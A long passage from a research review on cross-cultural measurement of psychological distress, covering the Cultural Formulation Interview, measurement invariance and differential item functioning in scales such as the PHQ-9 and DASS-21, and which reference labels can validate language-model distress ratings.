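The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in a part of Stockholm where about half the residents have roots outside the Nordic countries. Wallin, Galanti and colleagues (2022), in *Impact on routine psychiatric diagnostic practice*, compared 134 new patients who had the standard assessment plus the CFI with 122 who had only the standard assessment. They expected the CFI to lead to more diagnoses of depression and anxiety, more patients with several diagnoses, and fewer patients left without a diagnosis at the end.

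Clinicians diagnosed depression in 34% of the CFI group and 28% of the control group. The confidence interval ran from 17% fewer depression diagnoses to 75% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Among patients whose first language was not Swedish, the gap was wider (42% against 26%) but still not statistically significant. Anxiety diagnoses were equally common in both groups, and slightly more patients in the CFI group were still waiting for a diagnosis. Of the 12 comparisons in the main results, one was statistically significant. Native Swedish speakers who had the CFI were less likely to receive several diagnoses, which went against the hypothesis.

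The trial may have underestimated the interview's effect on diagnosis. Psychologists and nurses conducted the CFI and wrote down the answers, but a psychiatrist without CFI training usually made the final diagnosis, and nobody recorded how much the answers influenced it. The clinics also had long experience with patients from many countries, so the CFI may have added less there. But the trial may instead have overestimated the effect, because the staff knew which patients had the CFI, and any extra interview might lead to a more careful assessment. The researchers also didn't compare the diagnoses with an independent standard, so if the CFI did produce more diagnoses of depression among migrants, the trial can't show whether it uncovered missed cases or created false ones.

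Less is known about whether patients get better as a result. Wallin and colleagues measured diagnoses rather than recovery. Deshmukh, Lakhani and Paralikar (2026), in *Culture hidden in plain sight*, cite a review of 12 studies, 10 of which found the CFI helpful for at least one task, such as diagnostic reasoning or treatment planning. An interview can help a clinician with these tasks without changing how the patient fares. *Efficacy pilot study of the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview* examines efficacy with adolescents on an inpatient unit in Norway.

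### Length, rigidity and fixed ideas of culture

Clinicians have continued to complain about lack of time since the tool was revised. Deshmukh and colleagues analysed the published views of 128 clinicians in nine countries and found that lack of time and the rigidity of the script came up in the original field trial and again in later studies. Some of the researchers they reviewed want a short form for emergencies. Mabaso and Kotze (2020), in *Cultural formulation interview*, surveyed 75 psychiatrists and trainees in South Africa and found that fewer than half had heard of the tool.

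*The Content Validity of the Cultural Formulation Interview (CFI)* (Shariati, Keshavarz-Akhlaghi and colleagues, 2018) also raises doubts about the questions themselves. A panel of experts in Iran gave a Persian translation a content validity index of 0.51, where 1 would mean that they fully endorsed the questions. That is low, but it reflects the experts' opinions rather than how well the questions worked with patients.

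A deeper criticism is that the CFI can encourage clinicians to treat culture as a fixed trait. The questions about identity invite patients to name a background, which a clinician may then use to explain everything. Clinicians in several countries found these questions awkward to ask. Deshmukh and colleagues also describe the reverse problem, in which patients talked about family duties, money and relationships, and many clinicians listened carefully but did not see how these related to culture. Both mistakes come from equating culture with ethnicity. In the invented case, the important facts are the driver's sense of duty to his parents and his shame at church, and neither follows from his being Zimbabwean.

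### How accurate are clinicians without it?

A model's mistakes are hard to judge without knowing how often clinicians make the same ones. *U.S. Clinicians’ Recognition and Diagnosis of Cultural Concepts of Distress* (2026), in the journal *Transcultural Psychiatry*, examines this among American clinicians. An earlier master's thesis on the same subject, Chung's *Western Clinicians’ Diagnostic Accuracy of Culture-Bound Syndromes* (2021), gives detailed figures. Chung recruited 84 clinicians through the American Psychological Association and gave each of them three written cases. One patient had *hwa-byung*, the Korean illness of suppressed anger, one had *ataque de nervios*, and the third, included as a control, had generalised anxiety disorder. The clinicians, who could consult their diagnostic manuals, first wrote their own diagnosis and then chose one from a list.

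| Case | Correct, own words | Correct, from a list |
|---|---|---|
| *Hwa-byung* | 3 of 104 (3%) | 15 of 70 (21%) |
| *Ataque de nervios* | 7 of 86 (8%) | 19 of 66 (29%) |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 66 of 75 (88%) | 59 of 68 (87%) |

The figures are counts of diagnoses, not clinicians. In their own words, clinicians most often answered adjustment disorder, depression or anxiety for *hwa-byung*, and panic disorder or PTSD for *ataque de nervios*.

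Chung also asked which details had led to each diagnosis. In the *hwa-byung* case, most clinicians cited headaches and family or work problems, while few cited the patient's sighing or the wet towels she used to cool herself. When clinicians chose from the list, a third of those who gave a cultural diagnosis had relied on the patient's race, compared with one in 49 of those who gave a Western one. Some recognised that the case might involve an East Asian concept but chose the wrong one. Clinicians who rated their own cultural competence highly were, if anything, less accurate on *hwa-byung*.

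Chung counted only the local name as correct, so the 3% does not measure how many Korean patients American clinicians would help. A person with *hwa-byung* may also be depressed, and a clinician who diagnoses depression may still offer useful treatment. The volunteers came from more than 11,000 psychologists whom Chung emailed, so they may not be typical, and they judged a written case without being able to ask the patient anything. If a model named *ataque de nervios* more often than they did, it would have shown better recall of a glossary, which is little evidence of how well it judges the severity of someone's distress. The jump from 3% to 21% also suggests that a multiple-choice test could make a model's unprompted recognition look far better than it is.

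### Using the interview to test models

No published study appears to have had a language model conduct the CFI or to have used the CFI to score a model. The interview still suggests several ways to test one.

An evaluator could write cases in which the symptoms stay the same and only the patient's explanation changes. For the driver from Leeds, one version would contain only his opening complaint. Another would add his answers about his parents and the church, and a third would add the reassuring answers about the visa. Clinicians who know the community would decide beforehand which way each addition should move the rating. The set also needs a version with equally long but irrelevant details, because longer text alone may raise the rating. If every version that mentions Zimbabwe gets the same higher rating, the model is reacting to the stated identity and not to what the man said.

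The version with no explanation is closest to what chatbots receive, and often the best response to it is a question. A rubric based on the CFI could therefore check whether the model asks questions before drawing conclusions. It might give credit for asking what the person means by a phrase, what they think caused the problem and what worries them most, and deduct credit for guessing their culture from a name or a language. The rubric could start from an existing instrument for rating how faithfully and skilfully clinicians conduct the CFI.

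However, the Stockholm trial and the review by Deshmukh and colleagues both suggest that cultural information can be collected and then go unused. The rubric should therefore score separately whether the patient's answers affect the model's final judgment. Otherwise, a model could pass by reciting all 16 questions. The rubric should also allow for urgency by failing a model that explores the meaning of a metaphor before asking whether someone is safe. Both the field trial and the Stockholm trial excluded acutely suicidal patients, so neither offers evidence for a long cultural interview in a crisis.

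The CFI could also help settle disputed ratings. If a model rates a message as low risk and local readers rate it as high, a researcher could interview the writer, or use the informant version with a relative, to learn what the words meant and why the writer chose them. The researcher would need consent and a way to reach the writer, which rules out most collections of anonymous posts. People may also explain a message differently once the crisis has passed. The interview can show why a rating was wrong in one case, but not how often the model makes the same error across a population.

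The closest existing work uses ideas from cultural formulation to create simulated patients. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes a generator whose instructions cover idioms of distress, beliefs about causes, and how stigma and religion affect the relationship with the clinician. The designers assigned cultural identities independently of diagnosis and required variation within each culture, so that a model would not learn to link a group with a disorder. Reviewers checked whether the cases were clinically plausible and free of stereotypes, but the project did not match reviewers to the cultures in the cases. A simulated patient could therefore pass the review while using an idiom in a way that nobody in the community would.

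## How do psychologists test whether a distress scale measures the same thing in two groups?

An interview can show what a complaint means to one patient, but researchers with thousands of completed questionnaires have to look for differences in meaning in the pattern of answers. If tiredness goes along with low mood and hopelessness in one country but mostly occurs alone in another, the question about tiredness is probably a better measure of depression in the first country. Psychologists test for such differences with a simple model of how a person's state leads to an answer.

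### The factor model

For one item on a questionnaire, the model is:

x = τ + λη + ε

The person's answer is x, for example a number from 0 to 3 on the PHQ-9's question about fatigue. The person's level of the construct, such as depression severity, is η (eta). The loading, λ (lambda), is how much the expected answer rises when severity increases by one unit. The intercept, τ (tau), is the expected answer when η is zero. The residual, ε (epsilon), covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a new baby or a misread question, and averages zero. Each item i has its own loading and intercept, which may differ from one group g to another. Severity has no natural unit, so analysts usually set one group's average severity to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.

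Suppose the fatigue item has a loading of 0.5 in both groups, but an intercept of 0.4 in group A and 0.9 in group B. At a severity of 1, the expected answer is 0.9 in group A and 1.4 in group B. Everyone in group B scores half a point too high on this item relative to group A, and if four of the nine items had the same difference in intercepts, group B's totals would be 2 points too high. Now suppose both intercepts are 0.4, but the loading is 0.5 in group A and 0.8 in group B. The expected answers are equal at a severity of 0 but differ by 0.6 points at a severity of 2, so the item exaggerates severe depression in group B.

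The general definition of measurement invariance does not depend on this particular equation:

P(x | η, g) = P(x | η)

The left side is the probability of each possible answer given a person's severity and group, and the right side is the probability given severity alone. If the two are equal, knowing a person's group does not help predict their answers once we know how depressed they are. The groups may still differ in how depressed they are on average.

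### Four levels of invariance

Analysts test invariance in steps, and each step adds a requirement to the ones before it.

| Level | What must be equal across groups | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which factors | Describing the construct with the same structure |
| Metric | Loadings | Comparing how strongly depression goes with something else, such as income |
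| Scalar | Intercepts | Comparing group averages |
| Strict | Variance of the residuals | Treating equally depressed people as equally likely to score above a cut-off |

Most researchers stop at scalar invariance, which ensures that equally depressed people in the two groups have the same expected total. Screening programmes have a reason to also test whether the residuals vary equally in both groups, because if they vary more in one, more of its members who belong just below the cut-off will land above it by chance. Since the PHQ-9 offers only four answers to each question, many researchers replace each intercept with thresholds, the severities at which people move from "not at all" to "several days" and so on.

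To test a step, analysts fit the model with and without the new requirement and compare how well the two versions fit the data. A chi-square test can show whether the loss of fit is larger than expected by chance, but in a large sample even trivial differences are statistically significant. Researchers therefore rely on fit indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with one in which the items are unrelated, and its best value is 1. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's complexity, so lower is better. By the usual rule, invariance fails if the CFI drops by more than 0.01 or the RMSEA rises by more than 0.015.

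Zhou, Xu and Rief (2020) followed these steps in *Are comparisons of mental disorders between Chinese and German students possible?*, using PHQ-9 answers from 413 students in China and 416 in Germany. Their model had two factors, one for bodily symptoms and one for the other symptoms.

| Requirement | CFI |
|---|---|
| Same structure | 0.962 |
| Equal loadings | 0.938 |
| Equal loadings, except for three items | 0.959 |
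| Equal intercepts as well | 0.913 |
| Equal intercepts, except for three items | 0.957 |

Requiring equal loadings lowered the CFI by 0.024, so full metric invariance failed. The researchers then let the loadings for slowed or restless movement, loss of interest, and sleep differ between the groups, because these fitted worst. They did the same with the intercepts for movement, fatigue, and loss of interest. With these exceptions, the model fitted almost as well as the first one. Psychologists call this partial invariance.

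The cut-offs have a weak basis. In *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe*, Galenkamp, Stronks and colleagues (2017) noted that only a few simulation studies had proposed any, and none of these had examined more than two groups. A change in fit also doesn't show how many points a group's average is off.

### Testing one item at a time

Analysts can also look for differential item functioning (DIF) by comparing people who have the same total score. The Mantel-Haenszel method uses only counts. For example, 100 people in each group might have the same total. In group A, 60 report fatigue and 40 do not, so the odds of reporting it are 60/40, or 1.5. In group B, 40 report it and 60 do not, so the odds are 40/60, or about 0.67. The odds ratio is (60/40)/(40/60) = 2.25, where 1 would mean no DIF.

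The method then combines the results from all levels of the total score. Suppose that at a higher total, 80 of 100 people in group A and 64 of 100 in group B report fatigue. At each level, the analyst multiplies the number in A who report fatigue by the number in B who do not, and divides by the number of people at that level. The analyst does the same with the numbers in A who do not report it and in B who do. The combined odds ratio is the first sum divided by the second:

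(60×60/200 + 80×36/200) / (40×40/200 + 20×64/200) = 32.4/14.4 = 2.25

This is uniform DIF, because the odds ratio is 2.25 at both levels. It corresponds roughly to a difference in intercepts. In non-uniform DIF, which corresponds to a difference in loadings, the odds ratio changes with severity. Suppose 40 people in group A and 20 in group B report fatigue at the lower total, but 60 in group A and 80 in group B report it at the higher total. The combined odds ratio is then exactly 1, so the method doesn't detect the DIF. Researchers can detect such cases using logistic regression with a term that lets the group difference vary with the total.

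An odds ratio of 2.25 on one item may have only a small effect on the total score. If reporting fatigue adds one point, the two groups in the first example, where 60 and 40 people reported it, differ by an average of only 0.2 points on that item. DIF in several items can add up to a serious bias if it raises the same group's scores each time, or cancel out if it doesn't.

### A bias that these tests miss

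Matching people on total score cannot reveal a bias that all the items share. Many analysts instead match people on a smaller set of apparently unbiased "anchor" items, but this also misses the bias if the anchors share it.

The factor model has the same weakness. Suppose everyone in group B answers as if their severity were lower by an amount δ (delta), perhaps because admitting to distress is shameful. Their answers follow the equation:

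x = τ + λ(η − δ) + ε

These answers are indistinguishable from those of a group that is truly less depressed by δ and answers candidly. The loadings, intercepts and residuals appear equal, all four levels of invariance hold, and the analyst reports the difference in depression as real. A language model that underestimated one group's severity across all symptoms could pass these tests in the same way.

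The tests therefore detect bias that affects some items more than others. They are good at finding a badly translated question, but researchers need evidence from outside the questionnaire to find a general reluctance to disclose distress.

### Partial invariance and alignment

When a few items fail the test, researchers usually let those items' loadings or intercepts differ between the groups and use the remaining items to compare them. A common convention is that two items with equal loadings and intercepts are enough for each factor. Zhou and colleagues had five such items and estimated that the Chinese students were 0.15 standard deviations more depressed than the German students, a difference that was not statistically significant. The average raw totals, 6.99 and 6.77, were also close.

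This remedy depends on the remaining items being unbiased. For example, group B might score half a point higher than group A on five items and the same on the other four. The groups could be equally depressed, with the five items biased upwards, or group B could be more depressed, with the four items biased downwards. Researchers cannot tell which from the answers alone, so they have to rely on knowledge of the symptoms and the translation.

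Deciding item by item becomes impractical with many groups. Ten countries form 45 pairs, and analysts who release different items in different countries may compare each pair on a different set of symptoms. The alignment method avoids these separate decisions. Analysts first fit the model with every group's average severity set to 0, so that real differences in severity show up in the intercepts. A computer then searches for group averages and spreads that leave most loadings and intercepts nearly equal and concentrate the remaining differences in a few items.

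Suppose all loadings are 1, and group B's intercepts are higher than group A's by 0.3 on eight items and by 0.9 on the ninth. Alignment would place group B about 0.3 higher in severity, rather than at the average gap of 0.37, and treat the ninth item as the exception. This is sensible if the ninth item is poorly translated, but if it measures the symptom through which group B mainly expresses depression, alignment discounts the most informative item.

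### Results for the PHQ-9

In several comparisons, the PHQ-9 has worked much the same way across groups. For *An Analysis of Measurement Invariance of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9*, Sucitra, Novrianto and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,350 people online in Indonesia, Germany and the United States and found that all four levels of invariance held. The average answer per item was 1.87 in Indonesia and 1.90 in the other two countries, a gap of about a quarter of a point on the total score.

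The data do not fully support the researchers' conclusion that depressive symptoms are universal. For example, the PHQ-9 has no question about loneliness, so it cannot show whether loneliness is central to depression in Indonesia. People who answer online surveys may also be more alike across countries than the general populations are.

Galenkamp and colleagues used a much larger sample of 23,182 adults in Amsterdam, of Dutch, South-Asian Surinamese, African Surinamese, Ghanaian, Turkish or Moroccan origin. Strict invariance held, and a check of each item found no DIF. Yet the groups' scores differed widely. Among women, 8.5% of those of Dutch origin and 26.4% of those of Turkish origin scored 10 or more. The researchers attribute such gaps to true differences in depression. Their tests give good evidence that a few faulty items did not cause the gaps, but would not have detected a general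 tendency in some groups to report more or fewer symptoms. Only 28% of the people they invited took part, which could also affect the comparison.

Rewording a question may remove a bias. An earlier Dutch study by Baas and colleagues found that the item on movement worked differently for Surinamese and Dutch men. The item asks in a single question whether the person has been slowed down or unusually restless. Galenkamp and colleagues split it into two questions after people found it hard to answer in a trial of their survey. They suggest the split may be why they found no such difference.

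Items can also differ between groups without much effect on the total. Reich, Rief and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-cultural validation of the German and Turkish versions of the PHQ-9*, compared 191 Turkish immigrants in Germany who answered in German with 116 who answered in Turkish. The items on loss of interest, sleep, energy and appetite showed DIF. The group who answered in Turkish was 1.03 standard deviations more depressed when measured with only the five anchor items, and 1.04 with all nine items. The gap was large partly because 57% of those who answered in Turkish were psychiatric inpatients, compared with 5% of those who answered in German.

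Reich and colleagues also compared the immigrants who answered in German with 1,670 Germans without a migration background. The items on appetite and concentration functioned differently in the two groups, but the estimated gap between the groups was 1 standard deviation with or without those items. These results support comparing total scores, although the anchor items could share a bias and 116 people is a small sample for detecting DIF.

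The sleep item shows DIF most consistently. In the earlier studies that Reich and colleagues review, it differed between the English version and the Chinese, Spanish and French ones, and between the German and Russian versions. They suspect the wording, because the sleep items on two other depression questionnaires showed no such difference between languages. The PHQ-9 item combines trouble sleeping with sleeping too much. A researcher who saw only the DIF result might mistake a badly worded question for a cultural difference in insomnia.

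### Results for other distress scales

Other scales have failed more clearly. *A cross-sectional study examining the reliability and invariance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the DASS-21, a questionnaire on depression, anxiety and stress, with 12,059 students in ten countries and regions. Configural and metric invariance held, but when the researchers required equal intercepts, the CFI fell by 0.09 to 0.10, roughly ten times the usual limit.

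Such a failure can be seen in the answers to individual items. On the anxiety item about a dry mouth, students in Spain and mainland China had almost the same average (0.74 and 0.73). On another, about feeling scared for no good reason, the Spanish average was almost three times the Chinese average (1.23 and 0.43). A difference in overall anxiety would not easily explain both results.

Scalar invariance held across age, gender and whether students answered online or on paper, so language or culture is a more likely explanation than the survey format. The choice of model may also matter. Chen and colleagues let every item reflect all three factors to some degree, while earlier work they cite used a simpler model and found scalar invariance for the same questionnaire across nine countries and regions.

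Items can work differently even in groups that share a language. *Dimensionality, reliability, invariance, and item analysis* found uniform DIF in four of the 21 DASS items between students in Honduras and Colombia. DIF can also run in both directions within one scale, as *Cross-national validation of the Depression, Anxiety and Stress Scale for Youth (DASS-Y)* found with Lebanese and Chinese adolescents. At the same overall level of stress, Lebanese adolescents more readily agreed that they got upset about little things, by 0.80 logits (units of log odds). This is an odds ratio of about 2.2, close to the fatigue example. Chinese adolescents more readily agreed that they got annoyed when people interrupted them, by 1.02 logits, an odds ratio of about 2.8. Such differences partly cancel in the total score, but they would distort any judgment that relied on one of these items.

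*A comparative study of anxiety symptoms in Chinese and Rwandan adolescents* found only partial scalar invariance for the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety scale, and advised caution in comparing the two groups' average scores. *Revisiting the factor structure of the EURO-D, a depressive symptomatology scale* cites a study in which an alignment model for the EURO-D fitted acceptably across European countries. It also cites earlier research that found invariance in Latin American and Indian samples but not in Chinese or Nigerian ones.

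Bodily symptoms are especially hard to compare. Zhou and colleagues also gave their students the PHQ-15, a list of 15 physical complaints, and could not establish even partial scalar invariance after letting six intercepts differ. The Chinese students more readily reported a pounding heart, shortness of breath and fainting, while the German students more readily reported headaches and back pain. A total "somatization" score would hide these differences.

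### Is invariance necessary for comparison?

Many textbooks treat scalar invariance as a precondition for comparing averages, but large international studies often fail to achieve it. The political scientist Christian Welzel and colleagues argued in 2021 that researchers had overstated the problem. When nearly everyone in a country gives an answer at one end of a scale, the answers vary little, which tends to lower correlations and loadings. The test can then fail because the country's answers are extreme, even if people understood the questions. Welzel and colleagues would instead check whether national averages correlate with other measures as theory predicts.

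The point about extreme answers matters for distress scales because most people in the general population report few severe symptoms. In the Amsterdam study, about 95% of people of Dutch origin answered "never" to the question about self-harm and being better off dead. An item with so little variation can appear to work differently in two groups merely because one group is healthier.

Bart Meuleman and colleagues replied that checking a scale against outside measures also assumes comparable scores. This objection is especially strong for distress. For example, a suicide-risk questionnaire might be validated against official suicide rates. In a country where suicide is considered shameful, people may hide suicidal thoughts and officials may record some suicides as accidents. The questionnaire and the official rate would then agree, but both would be too low. Outside evidence helps most when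 its errors have different causes from the questionnaire's.

The psychometricians Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke have questioned whether scalar invariance should be required. They point out that it assumes the gap between two groups is the same on every item, after adjustment for the loadings. If the gaps differ, there is still an average gap, just as a drug that helps some patients more than others still has an average effect. They also object to discounting items that differ, because these items may reflect a real part of the construct. They prefer to keep every item and fit a model with equal loadings and intercepts, even though it does not fit perfectly.

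This suits the way clinics use the PHQ-9, since they act on the total of all nine answers, not just the five that passed a test in one sample. But the average gap between two countries depends on which items are included, and it could shrink or reverse if developers added questions about loneliness and headaches. A finding that one country is "more depressed" on the PHQ-9 therefore applies to the nine symptoms it covers, not to depression however it is measured.

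David Funder and Gwendolyn Gardiner argue that the usual standards are arbitrary and too strict, and that a comparison can still be meaningful when a scale fails them. The German and Turkish results support this view, because the estimated gap changed by only 0.01 standard deviations even though four items differed. Their argument is less reassuring about the DASS-21, which missed the standard by a wide margin.

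*The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) traces much of the disagreement to two different uses of tests. Psychologists developed invariance testing largely to make the selection of individuals fair, for example in education and employment, where they wanted to remove cultural influences on scores. Researchers who compare societies often want to study those influences, and may lose them if they drop every item that differs between groups.

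Distress scales are used both to compare groups and to select individuals. A health ministry that wants to know whether depression is more common in one region than another can tolerate some failure of invariance, provided that researchers recalculate the gap under different assumptions and show that the conclusion holds. Using a cut-off to decide who gets a call from a nurse is much closer to selection. Even if the average gap between groups is zero, a person can miss that call because two of the nine questions work badly in their language and put them below the cut-off. For such decisions, the defenders of invariance have the better case, although invariance can conflict with the separate requirement that a score predict outcomes equally well in every group.

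## What can a model's judgment be checked against?

Invariance tests miss any bias that affects every item, so evaluators also need to compare the model's judgments with reference labels from outside the model. They use four main kinds.

| Reference label | What it captures | How culture can bias it | What agreement would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire score | What people report when asked fixed questions | Reluctance to disclose, or symptoms that the questions leave out | The model can predict people's answers |
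| Clinician's rating | A trained observer's view of symptoms or risk | Unfamiliar idioms, or habits of local training | The model judges as those clinicians do |
| Community readers' rating | What a text conveys to people with a similar background | Norms that play distress up or down | The model reads the text as that community does |
| Later outcome | What happened next, such as a suicide attempt | Unequal recording and unequal access to care | The judgment predicts that event |

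### Questionnaires and local validation

Questionnaires are easy to collect in large numbers, but *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (2026), a review of datasets, warns that people may misremember their symptoms or give answers that make a good impression. Some PHQ-9 items also work differently across groups.

Many datasets rely on even weaker evidence, counting people as depressed because they post in a depression forum or write that they have a diagnosis. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) advises against both shortcuts. In a test described in *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025), models trained on such signals did well on more data of the same kind but poorly on patients whom clinicians had diagnosed.

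Even an established questionnaire needs local validation, because its usual cut-off may not suit a new population. *Detection of depression in low resource settings* (Kohrt, Luitel and colleagues, 2016) validated the PHQ-9 in rural Nepal. Focus groups first helped the researchers reword the questions, for example by mentioning the loss of the family's social standing (*ijjat*) in the question about letting your family down. The researchers then read the questions to 125 randomly chosen primary care patients. Counsellors who did not know the scores gave the same patients a structured diagnostic interview and found that 17 were depressed.

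With a cut-off of 10, the Nepali PHQ-9 correctly flagged 16 of the 17 depressed patients, but it also flagged 22 of the 108 who were not depressed. A flagged patient therefore had only a 42% chance of being depressed (16 out of 38). An evaluator can validate a model the same way, by treating its output as the screening score.

Kohrt and colleagues also asked patients whether they had "heart-mind problems", a common Nepali idiom. This question caught 16 of the 17 too, but it flagged 79 of the others. It worked better as a first step. If only patients whose heart-mind problems interfered with daily life went on to the full PHQ-9, half as many people would need it, and the procedure would still find 15 of the 17. In a meta-analysis of 20 studies that Kohrt and colleagues cite, idioms identified only 61% of people with depression.

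Other researchers also recommend local validation. *Validated Screening Tools for Common Mental Disorders*, a review covering low- and middle-income countries, found that many of the best tools were locally adapted, but it still advises testing a tool against a diagnostic interview in a pilot study wherever possible. *Is there a mental health diagnostic crisis in primary care?* adds that a questionnaire used alone misses depressed patients who score below the cut-off.

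The diagnostic interview may itself fit the culture poorly. The *International Depression Symptom Scale (IDSS)* draws on symptoms that people report across cultures, because Western measures leave some of them out. But when it was tested on 147 clinic patients in Myanmar, local psychiatrists made the diagnoses using an interview based on the DSM. If the scale detected depression that took a form outside the DSM, the result would have counted as a false alarm.

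Researchers in Mali avoided this problem but ran into another. *Reliability and validity of a perinatal depression screening instrument in rural Mali* describes a screener for *dusukasi*, the "crying heart". Its developers rejected a psychiatric interview as the standard, partly because *dusukasi* differs from the DSM's depression. They planned to count a woman as a case if she and a community health worker both said she had it. But the women and health workers agreed barely more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the researchers used the woman's own answer alone. The screener also relied on her answers, so reluctance to admit distress would have affected both the screener and the standard.

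*Approaches to the development of new screening tools that assess distress* concludes that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples lack a culturally valid reference standard for diagnosis. It recommends that, until one exists, culturally competent practitioners make the diagnoses and studies report how culturally competent those practitioners are.

### Screeners built from local idioms

Cork and colleagues reviewed 29 papers on assessments or treatments that included idioms or other cultural concepts of distress. Most of the researchers created new questionnaires from interviews with local people, and a few added idioms to existing ones. Most of the questionnaires had moderate to high validity, but not all did. In Uganda, for example, one instrument's anxiety scale was neither reliable nor valid enough. A Haitian depression screener identified an acceptable share of people with depression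 but flagged too many without it.

Researchers reported internal consistency more often than any other property, but it does not show that a scale is accurate. Of the 17 papers with information on how researchers translated the idioms into English, only one described every step adequately. None reported several independent translations in both directions, the review's top standard.

Cork and colleagues also caution against judging idioms of distress only by how well they detect a psychiatric diagnosis. The developers of a Sri Lankan depression scale concluded that only certain idioms helped detect conditions such as depression. Cork and colleagues saw a risk of the category fallacy in this conclusion, because the other idioms might have pointed to a local condition that the diagnosis does not cover.

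Only two of the 29 papers tested treatments. Both treatments worked better than the comparison condition, but it is unclear from either study whether the idioms were responsible. None of the papers developed an idiom-based measure for a majority population in the Global North, where researchers tend to treat English terms for distress as neutral.

### Clinicians' ratings

Clinicians can follow up an unclear answer and observe how a patient looks and speaks. Their own cultural background does not always have much effect on the scores they give. In *A cross-cultural comparison study of depression assessments conducted in Japan*, Targum, Nakagawa and Sato (2013) showed two videotaped interviews to 34 Japanese doctors and 23 American clinicians, who read subtitles. The two groups' average scores on a depression scale were around 30 and differed by about a point or less.

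The groups of raters differed significantly on two of the 20 item ratings. For one patient, the Americans scored sluggishness higher and inability to feel lower. However, the "patients" were volunteers following a script, and the scale has detailed scoring rules.

Raters have differed more on other conditions. Targum and colleagues cite research in which clinicians from India, Britain and the United States gave different scores to the same videotaped patients with mania. *A rasch model to test the cross-cultural validity* found moderate to large DIF between Southern Europe and the United States on most items of a schizophrenia symptom rating scale.

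Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) used psychiatrists' ratings as the benchmark for models in *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews*. They recorded interviews with 101 cancer patients at three hospitals. During each interview, a psychiatrist rated 39 items, covering symptoms and their effects on daily life, from 0 to 3. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash later rated the same items from the Korean transcripts.

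The models agreed closely with the psychiatrists. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.87 for GPT-4o, 0.84 for Claude and 0.82 for Gemini. When another psychiatrist re-rated 30 of the cases, agreement with the original ratings was 0.91.

The models' errors differed more than these figures show. Kim and colleagues counted a rating of 2 or more as clinically significant. Of 3,931 ratings, GPT-4o misclassified 248 by that threshold, Claude 301 and Gemini 355. Over-ratings made up 57%, 70% and 63% of these errors, respectively, even though the models had been prompted to choose a lower score when the evidence was unclear. Claude and Gemini, but not GPT-4o, found significantly more symptoms per patient than the psychiatrists did.

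A psychiatrist then reviewed every mismatch and attributed 29% to 39% of them, depending on the model, to ambiguity in the patient's words. The most common cause of the clear errors was misapplying the criteria for how frequent, lasting or disabling a symptom was. But in most of the clear under-ratings by Claude (44 of 68) and Gemini (71 of 96), the model had missed an indirect sign of emotion. A model that misses such signs could underestimate distress more in communities where people express it indirectly.

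The researchers marked the passage that dealt with each symptom, which gave the models an advantage they would not have in an ordinary chat. Most of the patients were women with breast cancer, and newer models have replaced those tested. All the interviews took place in South Korea, which is the main limitation for a cross-cultural claim. The high agreement shows that the models could reproduce these psychiatrists' ratings, but not that they would give equally distressed Koreans and Americans the same score. To test that, researchers would need interviews from both countries, each rated by clinicians from both.

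### When the label and the model share a bias

Suppose 30 of 100 people in a community are depressed, but 12 of the 30 talk only about headaches and tiredness. Clinicians who look for sadness label the other 18 as depressed, and a model trained on similar judgments flags the same 18. Measured against the clinicians' labels, the model's accuracy is perfect, although it misses 40% of the depressed people. A better model that flagged all 30 would appear to raise 12 false alarms.

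This circularity is especially likely when a language model produces the labels. *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* (2026) used Llama 3 to label social media posts, then compared a sample of the labels with human judgments. In one comparison, Llama flagged 97.7% of the posts that humans counted as positive, but only 27.6% of its flags were correct. It wrongly flagged advocacy, metaphors and posts about other people. Another model that made the same mistakes would score well against Llama's labels.

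A model can score well on test data and still have such problems. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) describes a classifier that scored about 0.9 out of 1 on its original test data but labeled sports banter as depressive symptoms with high confidence. The researchers built a replacement, but they caution that its labels and its filter for relevant posts both relied on language models, which may make the same mistakes.

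Circularity can also arise when a model chooses the posts. *MATCHA* (2026), a Chinese dataset, used a model to select posts with explicit evidence of a mental health problem. Three researchers checked 200 of the model's decisions, but the paper acknowledges that this tested agreement with the selection rule, not with a diagnosis. If the selection removes posts that only hint at distress, models evaluated on the dataset won't be tested on the hardest cases.

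### Later outcomes

A later outcome, such as a suicide attempt, is less likely to share the model's bias because recording it doesn't require anyone to interpret the original text. It is also a better test of predicted risk than a clinician's opinion. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance.

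But outcomes do not measure present distress, since many severely distressed people never attempt suicide. Records can also be biased. For example, hospital admissions leave out people who cannot reach or afford a hospital. Acting on a judgment can also change the outcome. If a person flagged by a model gets help and recovers, the flag may look like a false alarm. The same model can therefore appear less accurate in a community with better access to care.

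### Readers from the person's own community

People who share a writer's background may notice things that other readers miss. Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026), in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, tested this with 1,198 posts from six Reddit forums for men, women, non-binary people, veterans, mothers and fathers. They recruited 321 adults in the United States, who made 9,587 judgments. At least four readers from the writer's group and four from outside it rated each post.

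Readers rated each post as showing no distress, mild distress, or moderate or worse distress. Mild meant that the writer named a negative feeling but described no effect on daily life, or showed signs of coping. The top category required an effect on daily life, hopelessness, or any thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The researchers combined each group's ratings into one label per post, giving less weight to inconsistent readers.

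Insiders and outsiders saw some distress in almost the same share of posts (77.2% and 77.1%). Insiders matched their own community's label 82.3% of the time, and outsiders matched it 80.5% of the time (adjusted odds ratio 1.18, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.39). The researchers left each insider's rating out of the label used to check that person.

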